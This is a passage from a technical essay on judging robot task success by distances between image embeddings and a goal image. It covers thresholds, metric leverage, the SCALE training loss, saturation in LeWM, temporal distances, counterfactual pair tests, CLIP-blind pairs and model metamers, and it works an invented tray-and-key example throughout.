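Even if the embedding records the key, the robot may report success when the key is missing, because its verdict depends on how far a missing key moves the embedding compared with changes the person doesn't mind.

### One threshold for three changes

Take the tray by the front door again, with a new encoder and invented distances from the goal image.

| Change from the goal image | Distance | The person |
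|---|---|---|
| Key missing | 0.3 | Rejects the tray |
| Lamp brighter | 0.5 | Accepts it |
| Mug on the wrong side | 4.0 | Rejects it |

The designer has to pick one success threshold ε for all three.

| ε | Finished tray under the brighter lamp | Tray without the key | Mug on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Robot rejects | Robot rejects | Robot rejects |
| 0.4 | Robot rejects | Robot accepts | Robot rejects |
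| 0.6 | Robot accepts | Robot accepts | Robot rejects |

Any threshold loose enough to accept the finished tray under the new light also accepts the tray without a key. At ε = 0.4, the test rejects the finished tray under the new light and accepts the one without a key. A designer who tested only misplaced mugs would see nothing wrong with any threshold below 4.

If one number in the embedding represents the key, weighting it as in the second section fixes this. Multiplying it by ten turns 0.3 into 3.0, and any ε between 0.5 and 3.0 then classifies all three trays correctly.

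### How a joint-embedding world model plans

Much of the recent evidence on embedding distances comes from joint-embedding world models, which plan as described in the first section. Training reduces the squared difference between the embedding the model predicts after an action and the encoder's embedding of the next camera frame. An encoder that gave every frame the same embedding would bring this error to zero, so each model needs a way to prevent this collapse. DINO-WM keeps its pretrained encoder fixed. LeWorldModel (LeWM) trains its own encoder and adds a penalty that pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction.

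To plan, the robot encodes the goal image as z_g and scores each candidate sequence of actions by

J = ‖ẑ − z_g‖²

where ẑ is the embedding the predictor expects at the end of the sequence. In LeWM's standard set-up, the planner draws 300 random sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest J and draws 300 more that resemble them, for 30 rounds. Researchers call this search the cross-entropy method. The goal image affects it only through J, so a feature that hardly changes J has hardly any influence on what the robot does.

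### Metric leverage

Hu and colleagues call a direction's average contribution to the squared distance its metric leverage. The first section gave its value as 2λ, where λ is the variance of the embeddings along that direction. To derive it, let c and c′ be the coordinates of two independently chosen scenes along the direction, measured from the average:

E[(c − c′)²] = E[c²] + E[c′²] − 2E[c]E[c′] = λ + λ − 0 = 2λ

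On the tray, suppose each feature has its own direction and takes its two values equally often.

| Feature | How far it moves the embedding | Variance λ | Leverage 2λ | Share of average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug's side | 4.0 | 4 | 8 | 97.9% |
| Lamp | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 1.5% |
| Key | 0.3 | 0.0225 | 0.045 | 0.6% |

A probe could still read exactly whether the key is there, even though the key makes up only 0.6% of the average squared distance.

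Hu and colleagues prove that the gap between reading a feature and measuring with it can be as wide as one likes. In their construction, q of an embedding's d numbers hold the task state, scaled by a factor α, and the other d − q are unrelated to it and have variance 1. A linear probe recovers the state exactly for any α above zero. The correlation between squared embedding distance and squared task distance is

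ρ = 1 / √(1 + (d − q)/(α⁴q))

which falls to zero as α shrinks. The formula also shows that a feature needn't be faint to be lost. LeWM's embedding has 192 numbers, and the task state in Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, has six (two for the agent's position, two for the block's, and two for the block's angle). With α = 1, the state is as prominent as everything else, but ρ is only 1/√32, or 0.18, because the 186 unrelated numbers outvote it. Real embeddings are not laid out this neatly. Still, 0.18 is close to the rank correlation of 0.13 measured for LeWM, and a penalty that asks for equal spread in every direction gives the task no special weight.

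### Training the distance to follow the task

Hu and colleagues tested a remedy called SCALE, which adds a loss term to LeWM's training. At each training step, SCALE samples 4,096 pairs of frames, half from within the same short clip and half from different episodes. For each pair, it computes the squared distance between the embeddings and the squared distance between the true task states, which come from the simulator. The added loss is 1 minus the correlation between the two lists of distances. SCALE needs the true states only during training, and planning takes no longer than before.

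A control experiment checked whether SCALE works merely by making the state easier to read from the embedding. It used the same state information to train a small extra network to predict the state from the embedding. Like a probe, this network can amplify directions along which the embedding varies only slightly, so training it puts little pressure on the distance.

Each table cell gives the rank correlation between embedding distance and task distance, followed by the planning success rate in brackets. Planning uses a refined version of the cross-entropy method, and the success rates are averages over five search sizes.

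| Task | LeWM | LeWM with state prediction (control) | LeWM with SCALE | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 (63.9%) | 0.18 (69.1%) | 0.77 (68.3%) | 0.70 (51.7%) |
| Reacher (posing a two-jointed arm) | 0.18 (78.8%) | 0.17 (80.0%) | 0.53 (81.4%) | 0.46 (73.3%) |
| Cube (moving a cube with a gripper) | 0.00 (64.3%) | 0.03 (68.4%) | 0.56 (70.8%) | 0.46 (62.5%) |
| Two-Room (reaching a goal through a door) | 0.41 (82.5%) | 0.41 (83.3%) | 0.77 (92.7%) | 0.85 (98.2%) |
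| PointMaze (steering a ball through a maze) | 0.52 (80.9%) | 0.52 (78.7%) | 0.80 (83.4%) | 0.50 (90.4%) |

SCALE improved planning on all five tasks, by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points, or by 0.3 to 11.7 points with the original cross-entropy method. The control barely changed the correlations, though a linear probe recovered the Push-T state more accurately from it than from SCALE (R² of 0.98 against 0.95). It planned worse than SCALE on four tasks and worse than plain LeWM in the maze. Making a feature readable therefore improves planning less reliably than making the distance respond to it.

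However, the correlation alone doesn't determine how well a robot plans. On Push-T, the control gained 5.2 points with almost no change in correlation, and DINO-WM had a high correlation but the lowest success rate. DINO-WM's predictions there were about eight times as far off as LeWM's, relative to the spread of each model's embeddings. Hu and colleagues' bound on the planner's error, described in the first section, is also too loose to guarantee much in practice. Even with perfect predictions, the correlation must exceed 0.999 for the bound to guarantee that choosing among 300 candidates loses less than one standard deviation of their squared task distances.

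On Cube, a linear probe on plain LeWM could not recover one of the two numbers that describe the gripper's rotation (R² of −0.26, worse than always guessing the average), but with SCALE it could (R² of 0.99). SCALE therefore added missing information here as well as reweighting what was already there.

SCALE mainly requires the designer to list features and supply their true values for each training frame. For the tray, the list would include the key and the mug's position but not the lamp. SCALE divides each feature by its standard deviation, which helps by giving rare faults more weight. If one training tray in twenty lacks the key, a missing key counts as 4.6 units, compared with 2 if half of them lack it. Dividing a measurement such as the mug's position by its tolerance instead would tie the distance to what the person accepts. Either way, training fixes one set of weights, with the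 limits described in the second section.

The weight of the added term matters too. Hu and colleagues used 0.1 throughout. In a single training run on the maze, a weight of 0.03 raised success from 80.2% to 91.7%, and a weight of 1 lowered it to 75.2%.

### What the figure of 0.13 means

Hu and colleagues take the 0.13 on Push-T as a sign that the task state barely influences LeWM's distance. Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, reproduced the figure with LeWM's published weights but explain it differently. They redrew each of 4,000 Push-T scenes in the simulator with only the agent's position, the block's position or the block's angle changed. They then compared how far the embedding moved with the typical distance between two unrelated scenes (19.7).

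| Block moved by | Distance moved by the embedding, as a share of 19.7 |
|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 4% |
| 16 pixels | 59% |
| 32 pixels | 88% |

The image is 224 pixels wide, so the distance has nearly reached its ceiling, or saturated, once the block has moved a seventh of the way across. Beyond that point, all scenes look about equally far away. Most random pairs of scenes are that far apart, so they pull the correlation down. The rank correlation was 0.57 among the closest 0.1% of pairs, 0.41 among the closest 5%, and 0.11 among the other 95%.

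The block also affected the embedding far more than the agent did. Moving the block by one pixel shifted the embedding by 0.82 on average, about three times as much as moving the agent by one pixel. Copying only the block's position and angle from one scene into another reproduced 99% of the average squared distance between the two. Part of the low correlation may therefore come from the task state in Hu and colleagues' measurement, which gives the agent's coordinates as much weight as the block's. Distances in an embedding that gives the block more weight would not match task-state distances even without a ceiling.

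So "barely influences" is too strong for Push-T. A success threshold depends mostly on the short range, where the distance does respond to the block. Bhosikar and colleagues count the task as solved when the block is within 20 units (about 9 pixels) and 20° of its target. Whatever its cause, the ceiling harms a planner with a distant goal, because the robot can't tell whether it is getting closer.

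Their explanation is also limited because they measured saturation on only one task with one set of weights. That leaves the 0.00 on the cube task unexplained, and even 0.57 is a loose relationship. The block's influence is also hard to adjust. It took 52 of the roughly 101 directions in use to cover 90% of the embedding's response to the block's position, and the direction of that response changes as the block moves, so multiplying one number by ten, as on the tray, would not work here.

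Saturation probably doesn't explain another LeWM failure. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained LeWM on a scene with two balls. A white ball bounces by itself, and the robot has to steer a red ball to a target without hitting the white one. Embedding distance had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the white ball's position but −0.0008 with the red ball's, and planning failed. A ceiling on the distance alone would probably weaken the correlation for both balls, not just for the one the robot controls.

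Zhu and colleagues conclude that the encoder left the red ball out. The correlation alone can't show this, since a ball that was encoded but had very little leverage would give much the same result. But they also report that training the embedding to reveal where the objects are, much as in Hu and colleagues' control, substantially raised planning success, which would be surprising if the ball's position had already been easy to read. State prediction may be most useful where the encoder has dropped a feature, and calibration where the feature is present but faint.

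### Changing only the planner's objective

SCALE retrains the encoder, whereas *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* kept the encoder and predictor fixed and replaced only J. The test was in Two-Room, with a reproduction of LeWM that reached 47 of 50 goals at 25 steps away and 13 of 50 at 100 steps. The table shows why success fell with distance.

| True distance between two positions (arena units) | Average embedding distance |
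|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The distance between embeddings stops rising about 80 units from the goal and falls slightly beyond 120, so a robot far from the goal can lower J by moving away. Of the 37 failed attempts, 26 ended further from the goal than they began. A linear probe could still recover the position from these embeddings (see the first section).

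The study tested two replacements for J on both the reproduction and the original published weights, with goals 100 steps away. The first used the probe to turn each embedding into a position and measured the distance between positions. The second was a small network, trained only on the order of frames in recordings, that estimated how many steps apart two frames were.

| What the planner minimised | Reproduction | Published weights |
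|---|---|---|
| Squared embedding distance | 13 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Distance between decoded positions | 44 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Estimated number of steps | 49 of 50 | 17 of 50 |

With the reproduction's weights, the step estimate did better than the position estimate, although it was less accurate as a measure of distance in space. Two points on either side of the wall can be close in space but a long walk apart. For pairs equally far apart in space, the step estimate was 24% higher on average when the wall lay between them, while the squared embedding distance was 4% lower.

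With the published weights, the step estimate did worse than the linear probe. The step estimate's network was trained on embeddings of real frames, but the planner applies it to predicted embeddings, and the published predictor's embeddings were less accurate. The network's average error rose from 10.4 frames on real embeddings to 18.0 on predicted ones. Training it on predicted embeddings as well removed most of this gap, and the 17 successes in the table come from that version. The linear probe was apparently less affected by the inaccuracy.

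The evidence comes from one simple environment, with one training run per set of weights and 50 attempts per cell, though gains from 13 to 44 and from 7 to 35 are too large to be chance. A decoded distance also adds a risk, because unlike the squared embedding distance it contains only what the probe was trained to read. If a designer trained a probe only for the mug on the tray, the distance would be completely invariant to the key.

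### Distances that measure how hard a goal is to reach

The step estimate is a learned temporal distance, as is the dual goal representation in the previous section. Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, who was not part of the SCALE group, uses the same idea to train the encoder, with a distance that depends on direction. The cost of going from embedding x to embedding y counts only the numbers that increase:

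d(x→y) = Σᵢ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ)

Suppose an upright cup has the embedding (2, 1) and a tipped cup (0, 1). The distance from upright to tipped is 0, and the distance from tipped to upright is 2. The method, called Sense, trains the encoder to pick out, from a batch of states, the one that came later in the same recording. If recordings often show cups tipping but never righting themselves, the distance from tipped to upright grows without anyone labelling the event.

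In four small simulated worlds, Hu tested how well the return cost separated irreversible steps from ordinary ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sense scored 0.95–1.00. LeWM, judged by the length of each step in its embedding, scored 0.39–0.59. Hu also tested plans for goals up to 40 steps away. At 40 steps, plans with LeWM and two other standard methods failed in 38–52% of trials with the cup and 41–76% on a grid with a cliff, while plans with Sense failed in 0% and 1%. Sense did less well with a pendulum, failing in 33% of trials, compared with 49–65% for the others.

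Hu then gave the planner exact predictions from the simulator, and LeWM's failure rate hardly changed (54% with the cup, 42% at the cliff). This rules out prediction error as the main cause and leaves the distance as the remaining explanation. Hu describes the experiments as small in scale. They used tiny worlds, with 32×32 images and recordings of random actions.

A one-way distance would give false successes if it were used as the success test. If the goal image showed the cup on its side, an upright cup would be at distance 0 from it, and the robot would report success at once. Sense avoids this by planning with the sum of both directions, which is the ordinary sum of absolute differences. The direction still matters during training. When Hu trained with a symmetric distance instead, 33% of the cup trials ended with a tipped cup.

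Temporal distances aren't better for every goal. In *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021) trained robots to reach goal images with two kinds of reward. One was the cosine similarity between the current and goal embeddings, and the other was a learned estimate of the number of steps from the current state to the goal.

| Test | Cosine | Estimated steps |
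|---|---|---|
| Kitchen with several objects | 6.0% | 37.5% |
| Moving blocks between bins | 45.8% | 69.4% |
| Body poses, four-legged robot | 56.1% | 31.4% |
| Body poses, walking robot | 73.1% | 36.7% |

Mendonca and colleagues explain that the robot can raise the cosine most easily by matching its own position, so it learns to put its arm where the picture shows it and leave the objects alone. The Skew-Fit robot in an earlier section did much the same with its puck. An arm can cross the scene in a few steps, so the step estimate gives its position little weight and the objects more. The cosine works better in the pose tests, where the body is the goal. The success rates fit this explanation, though the experiment didn't measure how much each reward depended on the arm.

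A step estimate is also unreliable for judging success. In Hara and Suzuki's stacking task, which has a 2 cm limit, a hand 3 cm from its goal position has failed but may be only a step or two from success, so a threshold on the number of steps would tend to accept it. This is another reason to judge the result with a separate distance based on the list of features.

### Setting the threshold

With a distance chosen, the designer can set ε for a goal image in this order.

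1. Collect scenes the person accepts, covering every nuisance and the edges of every tolerance, and scenes they reject because of a single listed feature. The next section describes how to build such pairs.
2. Measure the distance from each scene to the goal image, using the robot's own camera so that the distances include its noise.
3. Compare the furthest accepted scene with the nearest rejected one. If the accepted scene is closer, put ε between them.
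4. If it isn't, no value of ε is right. Change the distance, add goal images or change the encoder, and measure again.
5. If some overlap remains, choose ε according to the cost of each kind of error.
6. Check the result on new scenes and on other goal images, since the same mistake can move the embedding by different amounts in different scenes.

Adding goal images is often the easiest fix. A finished tray under the brighter lamp is 0.5 from the original goal image. The person could take a second photograph under that lamp, and the robot could use the distance to the nearer photograph. If the embedding moves evenly with the light, no finished tray is now more than 0.25 from a photograph, and a tray without its key is still at least 0.3 away, so a threshold of 0.27 just separates them. A third photograph under medium light reduces the largest distance for a finished tray to 0.125, which leaves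 a comfortable margin. But the number of photographs multiplies with each nuisance or tolerance they have to cover. Three levels of light and three positions of the mug would need nine photographs.

*Wish you were here* uses a growing collection of this kind, which starts with the final states of successful demonstrations and adds the final state of every later success. In a test on plugging in an audio jack, this led to better and faster learning than a single goal or a fixed set. A signal from the environment, not the embedding distance, determined which attempts had succeeded. If the tray robot added scenes based on its own judgments, one false success would put a tray without a key into the collection, and the robot would accept every similar tray from then on.

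The same work also sets ε from demonstrations alone, without any rejected scenes. It measures how far the embedding moves over a fixed number of steps (five or ten, depending on the task) and sets

ε = μ + kσ

where μ is the average of these distances, σ is their standard deviation and k is a number the designer chooses. In one task, measuring over a single step made the threshold too tight, and learning suffered noticeably. Measuring over too many steps made it too loose, so that the agent earned rewards in states that weren't the goal, which can slow learning and lead to a worse result.

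This rule sets ε from how fast the embedding moves, without regard to which differences matter. Suppose that in half of the ten-step windows the mug slides into place and moves the embedding by 1.0, and in the other half the robot fetches the key and moves it by at most 0.3. Then μ is at least 0.5, so even with k = 0 the robot accepts a tray without a key. A designer can start from this rule but still needs to check ε against scenes the person rejects.

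When accepted and rejected scenes overlap, the choice of threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. A false success means the person leaves home without a key. A missed success means the robot keeps working on a finished tray, which wastes time and may knock something out of place. As an invented example, suppose people have judged 100 attempts, of which 60 were good and 40 were not, and that a false success is ten times as bad as a missed one.

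| ε | Good trays missed | False successes | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if a false success costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 2 | 22 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 5 | 13 | 58 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 15 | 17 | 152 |

With equal weights on the two kinds of error, the best of the three thresholds is 0.3, but with the higher weight on false successes it is 0.2, even though the robot then misses a third of the good trays. The weights can also differ between training and use, so a robot may need one threshold for its rewards and another for reporting to the person. The best threshold also depends on the share of bad attempts. If the robot improves until only five attempts in 100 are bad, false successes become rarer at every ε, and a looser threshold may be best.

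Some systems replace the distance with a classifier that estimates the probability that the task is done. If a false success has loss F and a missed one has loss M, the robot should report success when that probability exceeds F/(F + M), which is 10/11, or about 91%, in the tray example. This rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate. They were not always accurate in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, so the researchers chose a cutoff using separate validation tasks and gave the robot no reward when the probability fell below it.

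## Testing the representation for states it confuses

The procedure for setting a threshold relies on rejected scenes that each break one requirement. Making such scenes for every feature on the list also tests for collisions, but a full test must look for features that nobody listed too.

### Pairs that differ in one property

For each listed feature, the designer makes counterfactual pairs, each containing the goal image and an image that differs from it in that feature by just over the tolerance. For the tray by the front door, the second image might lack the key, or show the mug 5 pixels out of place when the person accepts 4. Large changes make the test too easy, because an embedding may move a long way when the mug crosses the tray but hardly at all when it shifts by 5 pixels.

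The designer also makes nuisance pairs, which differ only in lighting, background or distractors, such as a pen lying beside the tray. Pairs just inside a tolerance, such as two images where the mug is 4 pixels out of place in one, also count as nuisance pairs because the person accepts both images.

Exact pairs are easy to make in a simulator. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) makes them for counting by changing only the number of objects of one kind, and for position by placing the same object at different points on a clean background. Any change in a model's output must then come from the property that was changed. With a real robot, the designer can fix the camera, photograph the tray, remove the key and take a second photograph before the light changes.

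Searching existing photographs for pairs works less well. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that two natural images rarely differ in only one concept. A handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3, for example, also differ in style and stroke width. The paper pairs images to minimize the total distance between their embeddings, which assumes that this distance reflects similarity in everything but the concept. A designer testing a goal representation can't assume that, because the distance is what they are testing.

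A designer can also test the encoder on edited photographs. *CI-JEPA* (2026) compares how far an embedding moves when the background of a flower picture changes and when something covers the flower's centre. But the cover is a new object, and the encoder may respond to it instead of to the missing centre. As a control, the designer can make the same edit where it shouldn't matter, for example by painting over a bare patch of tray as well as the key. If both edits move the embedding equally far, the comparison gives no evidence that the encoder registers the key.

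Someone should also check that the person judges the two images differently. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to alter handwritten digits so that people would read a different digit. Their automated method worked on only 21% to 55% of the images, depending on the kind of change allowed. A vision-language model is a risky substitute for the person. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that such models could fail to identify the change even when given both the original and the altered image.

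Most counterfactual pairs should share the same lighting and background so that only one thing differs, but some should vary these too, because changes can cancel out in an embedding. If removing the key moves one coordinate by 0.3 and dimming the lamp moves it by −0.25, a tray without the key in dim light is only 0.05 from the goal.

### One error rate for each feature

The designer then encodes every image, measures the distance within each pair and counts how many pairs fall below ε. Invented results for the tray might look like this.

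| Difference between the two images | The person | Pairs | Robot accepts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key missing | Rejects | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Mug 5 pixels out of place | Rejects | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Mug on the other side | Rejects | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Lamp brighter or dimmer | Accepts | 300 | 291 | 3% |
| Different tablecloth | Accepts | 300 | 282 | 6% |

The false-success rate averages 7% over the first three rows, which is not close to the rate in any one row. The average also depends on how many pairs of each type the designer made. With 2,400 pairs for the mug on the other side instead of 300, it would fall to 2.1%, although the robot would still accept one in five trays without a key.

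The overall error rate for a single feature can also hide errors concentrated in a few cases. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) tested how often a search for one shape returned another of the same colour. The errors were concentrated in a few similar shapes, especially pentagons and hexagons. For the tray, it would make sense to split the key's pairs by where the key lay and whether its colour was close to the tray's.

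These rates depend on ε. To find out whether a different ε could help, the designer can compare every nuisance distance with every counterfactual distance for the same goal image and count how often the nuisance distance is smaller. Suppose the nuisance distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the distances for a missing key are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The nuisance distance is smaller in 6 of the 9 comparisons, or 67%, where chance would give 50%. An ε that makes no errors on these images exists only if the nuisance distance is smaller in every comparison.

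Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with a human judge if it gets this order right for every image. They prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with the judge. Given an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, a program could label any new image correctly by finding the nearest example. Some overlap is therefore normal, and *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) found that in SigLIP and SigLIP2, many pairs of images from one class were less similar than some pairs from different classes. It argues that this is desirable in a general-purpose encoder, which presumably has to register more than an object's class. For a success test, the overlap that matters is between the changes the person accepts and the ones they reject.

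### How many pairs to make

If the true error rate for a feature is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A designer who finds no errors in 300 pairs can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the rate after n pairs with no errors is about 3/n.

| Pairs with no errors | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
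|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One error in 300 pairs raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%. Each feature needs its own 300 pairs, and when many features are tested, some of the limits will be wrong by chance. To be 95% confident in ten limits of 1% at once, the designer needs about 530 pairs for each feature, with no errors.

The pairs must also be independent. Three hundred frames from one video of the same tray provide closer to one pair's worth of evidence than 300. The pairs should cover different goal images, mug positions, keys and lighting, in roughly the mix the robot will encounter. If the designer used some pairs to choose ε, the count should use new ones, because a threshold fitted to a set of pairs will perform better on that set than on others.

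These rates apply only to attempts in which a fault has occurred. Suppose the robot leaves the key out in half of its attempts and makes no other mistake, and the test wrongly accepts 20% of those trays. In 100 attempts, the test accepts 50 correct trays and 10 faulty ones, so one accepted tray in six is faulty. If the robot leaves the key out in only 2% of attempts, about one accepted tray in 250 is faulty.

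### When a probe finds a feature the distance misses

If a feature fails the pair test, training a probe on the same embeddings helps to locate the fault.

| Distances for the missing key | Probe for the key, on new scenes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than nuisance distances | Accurate | The representation handles the key |
| Overlap with nuisance distances | Accurate | The embedding records the key, but the distance gives it too little weight |
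| Overlap with nuisance distances | Inaccurate | The encoder lost the key, or the probe is too simple |
| Larger than nuisance distances | Inaccurate | The probe is too simple, or something else changed along with the key |

In the second row, the designer can keep the encoder and change the comparison, as the previous section described. In the third row, a more flexible probe is worth trying before replacing the encoder. In the last row, the person who lifted off the key may have nudged the mug each time.

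Probe results can also be misleading. Half of the probe's training images should show the key, so that always guessing "yes" scores only 50%. If someone photographed the trays with keys in the morning and the others in the evening, the probe may learn to detect the difference in daylight instead of the key.

Some systems show images to a language model instead of measuring a distance, and they too can fail to use information in the encoder. *VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi et al., 2026) describes a model that answered that a cup was on a surface when it was in a gloved hand. The encoder's features for knitted gloves were active, and the answer became correct when the question mentioned a mitten. This is a single case, but it shows that a wrong verdict doesn't prove a collision.

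### Pairs that one encoder merges and another separates

The tests so far can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to list. To discover such a feature, the designer needs a way to find collisions first and then work out how the colliding states differ.

One way to find states that a representation confuses is to compare two encoders. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) encoded photographs from two large collections with the caption-trained CLIP and the image-trained DINOv2, and kept pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2 (it is 1 when two embeddings point the same way). The researchers called these CLIP-blind pairs. They then looked for details that differed within the pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 pairs, such as which way a dog is facing. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

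GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine visual patterns. A second test, MMVP-VLM, has 15 image pairs for each pattern. A model has to match both images in a pair to the right captions, so guessing would score 25%. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of three caption-trained models got right on images 224 pixels wide.

| Pattern | OpenAI CLIP (428 million parameters) | SigLIP (877 million) | DFN (986 million) |
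|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| Presence of specific features | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| State and condition | 20.0 | 53.3 | 73.3 |
| Quantity and count | 20.0 | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Position and relation to other things | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Structure and physical characteristics | 20.0 | 40.0 | 46.7 |
| Text | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
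| Viewpoint and perspective | 13.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Average | 19.3 | 37.8 | 39.3 |

OpenAI's CLIP probably scored below chance because the researchers chose image pairs that it confuses. When two images have nearly the same embedding, CLIP tends to match both to the same caption and gets the pair wrong. According to the researchers, larger models and more training data helped only with colour and state. A model with 5 billion parameters averaged 33.3%. The models were weak on several properties that a goal image typically has to specify, such as orientation, position and whether something is present.

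Later work has raised the scores of the original CLIP model without solving the test. In *un2CLIP*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) retrained its encoder with the help of an image generator and reached an average of 32.6%, compared with 25.9% for DIVA and 31.9% for GenHancer, two similar methods. The score for orientation fell from 13.3% to 0, but that is a drop from two correct pairs to none. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting single patterns, because one pair moves a pattern's score by 6.67 points. On 15 pairs, a model with a long-run accuracy of 20% will score between 7% and 33% about nine times in ten.

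Even the averages are unreliable. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) reports 25.2% for GenHancer on the same CLIP model and 26.7% after adding its own method. That improvement is two pairs out of 135, while the two published scores for GenHancer differ by about nine pairs.

A designer can run the same search on the robot's own recordings. Ten thousand frames form about 50 million pairs, which a computer can compare quickly. The limits of 0.95 and 0.6 suit those two encoders, but other encoders spread their similarities differently. It is therefore safer to take a fixed share of pairs, such as the 0.1% that are closest in the goal encoder, and sort them by their distance in the second encoder, largest first. Someone then has to look at the top pairs, because the second encoder may separate two images by their lighting. Any difference that matters to the person is added to the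 list of features and gets its own counterfactual pairs.

This search can't find a blind spot that both encoders share. If neither encoder registers the key, both give similar embeddings to trays with and without it, so those pairs never reach the top of the list. Most caption-trained models failed on the same patterns, so a second caption-trained encoder would be a poor check on the first. An encoder with a different training signal is better, though it could still share a blind spot with the first. The search also can't show that an encoder ignores a feature if that feature never varies in the recordings.

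### Searching for different images with the same embedding

A search can also start from the goal's embedding and look for other images that produce it. As the first section described, Jacobsen and colleagues built images of one thing that had exactly the same class scores as an image of another. They also used a simpler task to show that high accuracy doesn't rule this out. They trained a network to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 10, and it got every case right. Yet they found a plane in which any point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer.

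They attribute this to the standard training loss for classifiers, not to a shortage of data. Once some features suffice to predict the label, the loss gives no incentive to use the others. The same could happen on the tray. If every training image with the mug on the left also shows the key, an encoder can predict the label "finished" from the mug alone.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, turned this kind of search into a general test. They start with an image of random noise and adjust its pixels until the network's activations at a chosen layer match those for a photograph. They call the result a model metamer, and accept it only if the match is much closer than for random pairs of photographs and the network gives it the same label as the original photograph. If a layer keeps everything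 important about the photograph, people should still be able to recognise its metamers.

People saw each image briefly and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For ten networks trained to recognise objects, people easily recognised metamers from early layers but were near chance on those from the last layers. Many of the last-layer metamers looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels, by matching views of the same image.

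Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers too, though they did better on those that people recognised more often. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of these invariances are peculiar to a single network. On MMVP-VLM, by contrast, different CLIP models failed on the same patterns. The two tests use different images, and noise-like metamers may depend on accidents of one network's training, while failures on natural photographs follow from what the captions leave out. A second encoder may therefore guard well against strange images but less well against ordinary ones, such as a tray without a key.

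A noise image with the same embedding as the goal shows that the encoder discards a lot of information, but a robot's camera will never produce that image. A more useful test of a goal representation would search over changes that can happen to the scene. In a simulator, a program could vary the objects' positions, colours and number to bring the embedding as close as possible to the goal's, while keeping at least one thing the person would reject. The cross-entropy method from the previous section could do this without gradients.

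A search that finds no collisions proves little about the representation. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that copied its input would pass their test, because its metamers would be identical to the original inputs. The search can also stop at a poor match, and it doesn't sample all possible metamers evenly, so it may miss the collisions that matter.

### Why training for robustness can cause collisions

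Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise. This training repeatedly searches for small changes to each image that would alter the network's answer, and teaches the network to give the original answer anyway. Recognition improved for every adversarially trained network they tested, but never reached the level of natural images.

As the first section noted, the same kind of training can also make classifiers miss changes that matter. Tramèr and colleagues explain why it is hard to choose how large a change a classifier should ignore. Let δ be the smallest change to an image, measured in pixels, that makes a person give a different label. If the classifier ignores all changes up to a size above δ, it must ignore the one that altered the person's label. If it ignores only changes up to δ, it may still react to a larger change that the person considers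 harmless. No size avoids both errors unless pixel distance matches the person's judgement, which it doesn't on the tray.

To measure this, they took 100 handwritten digits and found the nearest image of a different digit for each, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then copied over just enough of the difference to try to change which digit people saw. Forty people labelled the results. When the method could change only a few pixels (about 26 on average), people saw a different digit in 55 of the 100 images. On the images where people's label had changed, an undefended classifier agreed with them 80% of the time, while five classifiers designed to resist small changes agreed 27% to 58% of the time.

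One classifier had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test digits, changing each pixel's brightness by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 would not alter its answer. On 100 digits altered within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The guarantee was correct, but it covered changes that affected how people labeled the digits.

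Classifiers trained to resist larger changes did worse on the altered digits. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training helped, but the strongly defended classifiers still did worse than an undefended one. The experiments used only handwritten digits, the one vision task on which this kind of robustness was then achievable. But Tramèr and colleagues argue that the same conflict will arise for any images with small objects, because a small change can hide such an object.

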